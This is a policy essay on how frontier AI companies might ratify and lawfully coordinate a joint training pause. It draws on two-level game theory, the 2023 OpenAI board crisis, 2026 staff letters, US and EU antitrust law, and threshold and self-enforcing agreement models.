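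Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by The Straits Times, that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought after that warning would find it hard to claim that a pause had surprised them.

They could still sell their shares, and a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock lower. How much this would matter depends on how soon the company needs more capital. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would cover a long interruption. It had also agreed to pay for around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. The company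 would have to keep paying for this while training stopped, though it could use some of the machines to serve customers.

### The two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam analysed the general problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which treats an international negotiation as two games that the same negotiator plays at once. Negotiators bargain with one another over a text (Level I), and each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it (Level II). Putnam called the set of Level I agreements that would gain enough support at home a "win-set". Because constituents must accept or reject the text as it stands, a deal can last only if it lies inside every party's win-set.

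Ratification in his sense includes any decision at home needed to approve or carry out the deal, with or without a formal vote, so the idea fits companies. Engineers have no vote on a pause, but they run the training clusters and would have to stop them.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a party breaks a deal because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant to comply but could not get the deal ratified. A rival that sees a developer resume training may not be able to tell which has happened, though the right response depends on it. Threatening a penalty may deter a company that is cheating, but it won't help a chief executive whose board has rejected the deal.

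A negotiator with a small win-set, meaning few deals their company would approve, has some advantage in bargaining, since "my board will never accept that" can persuade the others to give way. This advantage also gives negotiators a motive to exaggerate the opposition inside their own companies. But if the win-sets are really small, there may be no deal.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are negotiating a pause in training. The figures here are invented and give the range of lengths, in weeks, that each faction would accept:

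| Faction | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0–12 | 0–10 |
| Board | 4–16 | 2–20 |
| Staff | 8–26 | 6–30 |
| Acceptable to all three | 8–12 | 6–10 |

The staff have minimum acceptable lengths for a pause because some of them would regard a very short one as publicity and resign. If faction *i* accepts any pause from *m*ᵢ to *M*ᵢ weeks, a company's win-set, the range all its factions accept, runs from the largest *m*ᵢ to the smallest *M*ᵢ. The two companies can agree on a pause of eight to ten weeks.

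Now suppose a foreign rival releases a strong model, and B's investors cut their maximum from ten weeks to seven. B's win-set shrinks to six or seven weeks, while A still needs at least eight. No pause length can then be ratified by both companies, even though each could still ratify some pause.

Stronger support for pausing can do equal damage. Under the original figures, if an alarming internal test led A's staff to raise their minimum from eight weeks to 14, A could not ratify a pause of any length, because its investors would accept no more than 12.

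Only the highest minimum and the lowest maximum matter in this model. B's board could double its maximum to 40 weeks without changing anything. So average opinion inside a company is a poor guide to what its negotiator can accept, and a negotiator should spend the most effort on the faction that sets the limit.

Assuming that every faction has a veto overstates the power of some of them, such as Anthropic's public shareholders. The range of pause lengths each faction would accept can also change with the agreement's other terms. Investors might tolerate a longer pause in training if the company could keep selling its existing models, and staff might settle for a shorter one if the company used the time for safety work they could see.

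Outside pressure can also widen a win-set. Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. A faction in each government already wanted the policy that other countries were requesting, and the foreign pressure helped it prevail. Similarly, safety researchers who cannot persuade their company to pause alone might persuade it to join a deal in which rivals pause too.

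### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority when they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote over them. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave few details. Within three days Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of about 770 employees threatened to leave, as Gioino recounts. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

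In Putnam's terms, the board made a decision outside the win-sets of its staff and investors. The formal rules gave those groups no say, but the directors could not run an AI company without researchers or computers. The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. Many also had a financial stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

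Fried and Idan Reiter compare the OpenAI episode to the history of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. After boycotts and divestment by several American states, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights in 2022, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of a mission can hurt it if they go further than investors will tolerate. Fried says that OpenAI's directors similarly "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the people most concerned with safety left. He regarded Anthropic's arrangement in June as more workable because investors could remove the trustees, who would therefore know not to go too far.

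Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the directors had not dismissed Altman. The crisis also did not test a pause. Safety was reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal, but the directors did not ask staff to stop training anything and gave them little reason to take the board's side. A board that explained a pause in advance, with the chief executive's support, would be in a much better position.

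A joint pause would also weaken employees' threats to quit, unless a well-funded developer had stayed out of the agreement. In 2023, OpenAI employees could have moved to Microsoft and continued their work. If the main rivals had all stopped the same kind of training, a researcher who disliked the pause would have fewer places to do that work.

### What staff have said since July 2026

Staff matter to ratification partly because they are hard to replace. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and yearly revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice Anthropic was known for, though thezvi suspects that some candidates say this because they think it will help them get hired. If Amodei is even partly right, abandoning a safety promise could drive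 away people the company worked hard to recruit.

The largest display of staff opinion is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement for employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. These tools could be used later. The Decoder noted that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause, and that its signatories disagreed with one another.

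GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 are anonymous. The count reached 1,224 by the next day, when thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies. Fortune (2026) put the count above 1,300 in September.

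The 533 signers at Anthropic are about a tenth of its workforce, based on the September headcount. That is a large number for a public letter, but it doesn't show much about what the other nine-tenths think. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have seen the letter or may avoid signing things. Management's involvement also makes the result harder to interpret. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their bosses. Nearly a quarter of them still withheld their names, perhaps because they worried about colleagues, future employers or the public.

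The statement was also broad enough for people with very different views to sign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, signed it and resigned six weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he called on colleagues to rethink their work. Amodei also signed the statement and still calls a pause undesirable.

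Some people who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that "Jacob is correct", according to Axios. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Anthropic responded that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, which overlaps with what Coxon wanted. His resignation shows that at least one employee found the company's course intolerable, but not how many others do. Each such departure also leaves a workforce slightly more willing to continue. Other researchers had left Anthropic and OpenAI in February, including one at OpenAI who cited ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

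On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the companies to stop training new models. The two options under discussion, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), were to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that both executives and researchers disagreed about whether to continue. Neither company announced a general halt. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, while OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

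Axios's two dozen sources are close to the decisions, and several of them describe the same arguments, which is better evidence than one resignation. But so few sources can't establish what thousands of employees think, and the reporting could overstate worry because reporters looking for alarm will hear more from people who are alarmed. It could also understate worry if employees are afraid to speak. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier developers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

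A negotiator would learn much more from a secret ballot with a known turnout, provided that the ballot covered particular terms. Someone who supports a pause in general may still reject a six-month pause that leaves out China.

### Ways of taking the decision

An executive decree is the fastest method and keeps the company's bargaining position private. It suits a founder with voting control better than a chief executive whom others can dismiss. Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, too quickly for any board to deliberate much. Such an endorsement can start a negotiation, but rivals would be unwise to treat it as a company's acceptance of a pause.

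A board vote puts the decision to the people with legal authority and makes them consider what the company would give up. The vote is more useful if the minutes record who dissented and why. A negotiator can then see whether a director who opposes a six-month pause would accept three months, and whether the dissent is large enough that replacing one or two directors could reverse the decision. Directors may be reluctant to leave such a record because stockholders can sometimes obtain minutes in litigation.

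Consulting staff can reveal problems before the company signs. Managers could hold a confidential poll on the draft, report turnout and results by department, and answer the main objections. With several thousand people consulted, the draft would probably leak, and a rival that learned what A's staff would accept could bargain more precisely. Asking about a range of terms rather than the current offer would reduce this risk. Asking staff and then ignoring their answer could also anger them more than not asking at all.

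A binding staff vote would give the clearest mandate from employees. Unions already ratify contracts this way, and their negotiators can badly misjudge what members will accept. In September 2024 leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing recommended a contract with a 25 per cent pay rise, and almost 95 per cent of voting members rejected it. Members rejected a second offer in October and accepted a third in November, with a rise of 38 per cent, by 59 per cent to 41. The first two votes revealed the lack of support before a contract took effect, but rejecting the offers meant a strike of more than seven weeks.

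A developer would struggle to copy this. Directors cannot simply hand their legal responsibility to employees, so the board would have to make the final decision. Employees who own stock would be voting on something that affects their own wealth, and the company would have to decide whether the votes of sales staff should count as much as those of the researchers who understand the risk. A reasonable arrangement for a contested pause would be a confidential staff poll followed by a board vote with recorded dissent. This would take a few weeks, an acceptable delay unless the danger was immediate.

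### Signs of a missing mandate

Outsiders will rarely see a board's minutes, but they can ask a company which body approved a promise and which body could cancel it. If the company names only its chief executive, it has probably not settled who has the authority to make or cancel the promise. Even a properly approved promise may not last, because a company can revise its own policies, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

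It is useful to compare what executives tell the public with what the company tells investors, because misleading investors carries legal penalties. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not pace development alone and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. This is compatible with Amodei's call for limits on the whole industry, but it would be hard to reconcile with a promise to slow down regardless of what rivals did.

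A company may also do less than it promised once the people responsible start carrying the promise out. thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let embedded evaluators in but haven't given them all the access they were promised, because full access is expensive and exposes trade secrets. If so, the staff who protect those secrets may not have accepted the promise when their chief executives made it.

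Moving people and money is harder to fake. When Anthropic delayed its next large training run in November, it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and began moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. If a developer announced a pause but left every team, budget and bonus target unchanged, its staff would have good reason to expect work to resume soon.

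## Keeping a joint pause within competition law

A joint pause may be illegal even if every company's board approves it, because the companies compete with one another. Competition (antitrust) law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices. It treats agreements to produce less or sell later in much the same way, because they also harm customers. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

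### How an American court would judge a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A plaintiff first has to show an agreement, which need not be written or signed. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred one among film distributors who had all received the same letter proposing restrictions on cinemas. Each could see that its rivals had received the letter too, and they all went along with the proposal. Companies that act alike for separate reasons have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Court threw out a suit against telephone companies because it alleged little more than parallel behaviour.

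An agreement breaks competition law only if it also restrains trade. A joint pause would almost certainly restrain trade, because it would keep better models off the market for a time.

The court then chooses how closely to examine the restraint. It judges most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A few kinds are illegal per se, so the court condemns them without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output normally fall into this group, as the Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The Court still applied the rule of reason to the limits on televised college football in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. It then struck the limits down. AI developers can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would struggle to argue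 that a joint pause should also be judged under the rule of reason.

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. For a pause, the plaintiff might suggest outside testing as that alternative, or letting each company set its own delay.

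The companies would want to defend a joint pause on safety grounds, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is an obstacle to that defence. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Without finding that cheap engineering was safe, it held that Congress had already chosen competition and that courts applying the rule of reason could not reconsider that choice for one industry.

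AI developers would be making a similar argument if they said that racing one another makes them careless. They would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition. For example, customers can't easily tell whether a model is safe, so a common test could help developers compete on safety. But this argument supports shared testing much better than it supports a halt in training. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers, but few company lawyers would want their company to be the test case.

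Losing an antitrust suit over a pause would be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials support the pause. In an invented example, if an agreed delay cost each of 20 million subscribers $2 a month for six months, their total loss would be $240 million. The award would be $720 million, and any one of the companies could be liable for all of it.

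### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claims that the companies largely made the alleged agreement on 12 September, when rival leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs also think AI should slow down for safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they call the companies' plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint, and trace it to the employees' statement of July.

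The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement existed. The September posts endorsed a direction but set no limit, date or measure, and the companies were still publishing different proposals in November. American law also protects competitors who jointly petition the government, and the July statement was a request to Washington.

Private contacts between the companies could help the plaintiffs more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. If those talks dealt with hacking methods and defences, they probably pose little legal risk. Emails about when each company planned to release its next model would be riskier.

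### The European rule and its exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a cap on training would match several of these. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the European Commission need not prove that it had that effect. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

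The same article exempts an agreement that meets four conditions, which the companies have to prove:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It leaves competition alive in a substantial part of the market.

An agreement with a public purpose has passed this test before. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. An American court following the engineers' case would have had trouble counting that benefit.

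An AI pause could perhaps meet the second condition, because a catastrophe would harm subscribers too. It could meet the fourth if the companies kept competing with their existing models. Indispensability would be harder to establish, because the companies would have to show why a shorter pause, or better safeguards without a pause, would not give the same protection. They would also need evidence of how much the pause reduced the risk, which nobody can calculate the way the Commission calculated electricity savings. European officials also seem unlikely to start from the developers' view of racing. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reported in September that Europe's top enforcer was raising concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

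### Two agreements about car emissions

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a deal with California to keep cutting their cars' emissions faster than the first Trump administration planned to require. The next month, the US Justice Department began investigating whether the four had made an illegal agreement with one another. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in the department, later told Congress that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The head of the antitrust division denied any political motive.

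The European case ended in July 2021 with fines of €875 million. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly from 2009 to 2014 to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had assured one another in this way that nobody would clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing.

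The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or market division. It also told the carmakers which of their joint work was acceptable: standardising the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing dosing software.

The carmakers in the California deal promised a public regulator that they would do more than federal law would soon require, and each remained free to go further. The German companies instead agreed privately on how far each would go. The Justice Department closed its inquiry into the California deal without any court ruling that the deal was lawful, which limits the comparison. Competition authorities can also pursue agreements made for a good cause, as Brazil's did when grain traders refused to buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land.

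Developers who agreed to a joint AI pause could claim a public purpose, as the carmakers did in California, but they would also be limiting technical development, as the carmakers did in Europe. Judging by these two cases, they would face less legal risk if each company made its commitments separately and openly to a regulator, and if those commitments set a minimum level of safety rather than a maximum level of capability.

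### From shared findings to a cap on training

An agreement carries more legal risk when it limits what companies may build or sell than when it covers only what they know. The ranking below is a judgement based on typical terms, and bad drafting could change the position of any row.

| Form of cooperation | Example | Exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Telling rivals about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards | Low | Each company still decides what to build and sell |
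| Common test standards | Using the same test of hacking ability | Low to moderate | A test can favour the companies that wrote it |
| Common release condition | Releasing no model that fails the test | Moderate to high | Rivals promise to withhold products |
| Agreed delay | Waiting 60 days before each release | High | Rivals fix when they will compete |
| Agreed cap on training | Training nothing above a set amount of computing | Highest | Rivals limit how good their products can become |

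The official support for the top row comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports could follow that model. It describes discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as closer to illegal conduct. Even sharing a safety finding can raise antitrust risk if it reveals what a rival's unreleased model can do.

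For the arrangements in the middle of the table, the legal risk depends heavily on how companies make the promise. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure, the legal risk is low. A formal contract among the companies might be automatically illegal. In an intermediate version, each company signs a contract only with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product, and a court may treat the separate contracts as one agreement among the companies.

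### Ways to make cooperation lawful

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The reply can take months, although during the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised to answer within a week for urgent projects. The letter does not bind subscribers or state governments, and the department may later change its mind. Mondaq notes that judges may still find such guidance persuasive. The department would probably approve joint testing more readily than a cap on training, because courts may treat a cap as illegal per se.

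The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying body by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages, not triple. This protection does not extend to the companies taking part. The Act also protects joint research ventures, but generally not agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause would. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the Act as only partial protection. To qualify, a standards body must be open and balance the interests of those affected, which takes time. Without these safeguards, large companies can use safety to exclude a rival. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused immunity to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a meeting with its recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code.

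A statute requiring developers to stop at a given capability threshold would solve more of the problem, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. Encouragement from officials gives much weaker protection. Oil companies argued in the 1930s that federal officials had known about and accepted their joint purchases of surplus petrol, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1940. Executives who agreed to a pause at the White House could not rely on the president's approval alone.

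The Defense Production Act offers an intermediate option. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for a pause would require an administration that wanted one and a convincing reason why stopping work served the national defence.

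Congress could also pass an exemption. A broad enough exemption could block private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones, which no letter can do. But legislators would have to define which coordination is permitted in a field that changes quickly, and the exemption might long outlast its purpose. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would model the exemption on the existing one for sharing information about cyber threats. That model would suit sharing findings better than agreeing to limit development.

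Finally, each company can decide on its own to pause. This is the safest course legally, but every company remains free to resume whenever it likes. Public offers to pause can also create legal risk if they resemble bargaining. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used an investor call to tell a rival the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and did not need to show that the rival had accepted. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement has a similar conditional form, though its aim is very different. Addressing such an offer to a government, and leaving out prices and release dates, should lower the risk.

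### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He also proposed a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI saw no need for one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

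Critics think the companies want protection from rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

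Kanter's point is persuasive for shared findings and most joint testing, but it doesn't resolve the issue Amodei raised about limits to the pace of development. Kanter also said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, which would make a lawful way to pause together unnecessary. But if competition itself prevents companies from waiting, a pause will need either a statute that requires it or an exemption from competition law that lets companies agree to it.

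Ferguson's suspicion applies most strongly to a cap. If the leading companies set a limit just above their own current models, newcomers that signed could catch up but never overtake them, and an exemption would take away the newcomers' right to sue. An exemption that covered only information exchange would carry much less of this risk.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists about an exemption. Most opposed one but saw value in official guidance. Its report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), does not give the number who answered, so it shows the range of expert opinion better than how common each view is. One respondent preferred guidance but, citing the engineers' case, warned against letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition. Guidance that declared a pause lawful on safety grounds would face that objection in court.

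By early December, officials had shown interest in issuing guidance but had announced none on joint pauses. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber statement for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer, but none had yet requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The two agencies are separately revising their general guidelines for collaboration among competitors, last issued in 2000, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, submitted a comment asking them for more certainty for joint safety testing. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes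 it as guidance on how companies should handle the technology and comply with existing law.

The most concrete bill, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not finished that bill by 1 December, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to add chip export controls to it. On the terms reported in September, the Banks–Schiff proposal would protect the activity in the top row of the table above, but an agreed delay or cap would remain as exposed to competition law as before.

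The FTC is also investigating AI companies, but over consumer protection. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes this inquiry from the agency's 2024 study of how cloud providers' partnerships with AI developers affect competition. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation. Its power over deceptive claims could still matter to a pause, because a company that advertised a pause to customers while secretly continuing to train could face a case for misleading them.

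## Making acceptance depend on what others do

A developer with a mandate and a lawful way to pause may still hold back because it expects its rivals to keep training. It can respond by attaching a condition. Conditional acceptance takes effect, or continues, only if certain things happen, usually that others accept too. A developer that is willing in principle can make at least four offers:

- Pause alone and hope that others follow.
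- Promise to match, pausing once named rivals have paused.
- Sign a pact with a participation threshold, which binds nobody until a set number or share of parties has accepted.
- Join a pause at once but keep the right to stop if a rival defects.

### A game with five developers

Suppose there are *n* developers. Each one that pauses loses *c* in sales and research time. Its pause also gives every developer, including itself, a benefit *b*, because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt them all. If *k* developers pause, each of them ends up with *kb* − *c*, and each of the others with *kb*.

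The difficult case is when *b* < *c* < *nb*. Every developer is then better off if all pause than if none do, but each gains by leaving the pausing to the others.

Take *n* = 5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 7 (invented figures). A developer that pauses alone gets 3 − 7 = −4, so nobody does. Two that match each other still lose 1 each. Pausing starts to pay when three do it:

| Signatories required | Each signatory gets | Each free rider gets | All five together get |
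|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 8 | – | 40 |

A threshold protects a willing developer from being the only one to sign and getting a payoff of −4. It can also discourage developers from leaving. If a pact needs three signatories and has exactly three, any developer that leaves ends the pact and gets 0 instead of 2. A threshold of five gives everyone the highest payoff, but it also gives every party a veto.

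A promise to match can work like a threshold if enough companies make it. But if five companies each promise to pause once the other four have, nobody moves first, so they need a common starting date. Anthropic said it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but left open which companies count as leading and who would verify that they had stopped. Until someone settles both points, a rival can't tell whether its own pause would trigger Anthropic's.

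A higher threshold also exposes the pact to more companies' internal politics. Suppose each signatory's mandate holds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A signatory's expected benefit is 2*p*³ from a three-party pact and 8*p*⁵ from a five-party one, so it should prefer the larger pact if *p* > 0.5. At *p* = 0.9, the expected benefits are about 1.5 and 4.7.

For someone who wants as many developers as possible to pause, the larger pact is better only if *p* is above about 0.77, because the expected number pausing is 3*p*³ under the smaller pact and 5*p*⁵ under the larger. When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.77, signatories would choose the larger pact even though it reduces the expected number of developers that pause.

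Mandates are probably not independent. An alarming incident could strengthen all of them, and a strong release from a company outside the talks could weaken all of them. If they tend to hold or fail together, a threshold of five is less risky than this calculation suggests.

The right to stop is meant to deter cheating after a pause begins. Suppose all five have paused for a fixed term and the payoffs above are monthly. A developer that secretly resumes gets 12 a month instead of 8. If the others notice and all resume too, it gets 0 from then on. It gains 4 for each month of undetected cheating and loses 8 for each month that remains afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only near the end. If detection takes two months, the risk of cheating is in the last three months. Tying the end of the pause to a safety milestone makes that period harder to exploit, because nobody knows in advance when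 it begins.

The threat to end the pause must also be believable. After one company defects, the remaining four still get 5 each if they keep pausing and nothing if they all resume development, so as a group they would rather tolerate the defector than punish it. But if each can leave the pause separately, each faces the same temptation as the defector, and the pause may collapse one company at a time. Ending the pause automatically after a defection makes the threat believable, but sometimes destroys a four-party pause that was worth keeping.

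### Why the stable group is small

The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem among states in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since no court can force a state to stay in a treaty, he looked for treaties that would survive even if every state were free to join or leave. A treaty is self-enforcing if no signatory gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the remaining signatories would respond.

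With the figures above, the self-enforcing group has three members. If one of five developers leaves the pause, the other four still prefer to pause, so the one that left gets 12 instead of 8. A developer in a group of four also gains by leaving, getting 9 instead of 5. But if one of three leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to pause, so the pause ends and the one that left gets nothing.

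For the same reason, a threshold is weaker if signatories can easily lower it. A developer may refuse to sign a pact that requires all five parties because it expects the other four to go ahead without it. Requiring all five therefore helps only if lowering the threshold would be slow or embarrassing.

Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties could attract a large share of states only when cooperation achieved little. If pausing cost 13 instead of 7, every developer would be indispensable and all five would stay, but each would gain just 2. If it cost 4, a full pause would be worth 55 to the group, but only two developers would keep pausing, and the group would get 22. So an agreement with many signatories may be one that gains them little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make a similar argument about shallow treaties.

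### When developers differ

The game assumes that all developers see the same danger. For a developer that sees no risk, *b* is near zero, so it would lose 7 by joining a five-party pause and gain almost nothing. It would not join at any threshold, and a threshold of five would let it block the pause for everyone else. Zuckerberg's position puts Meta close to this case. The other four could set the threshold at four and get 5 each, unless the company outside gained so much ground that they no longer thought the pause worthwhile.

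Competition makes a full pause more valuable to developers without making any one of them more willing to join. Suppose only 2 of the cost of 7 is lost research, and the other 5 is business lost to four rivals, 1.25 to each that keeps training. If everyone pauses, nobody loses business and each developer gets 13 instead of 8. As more rivals join, a developer loses less business by pausing, but one that stays out avoids the research loss and takes business from more rivals. The two changes in business cancel out, so staying out still leaves a developer 4 better off than joining, however many others have joined.

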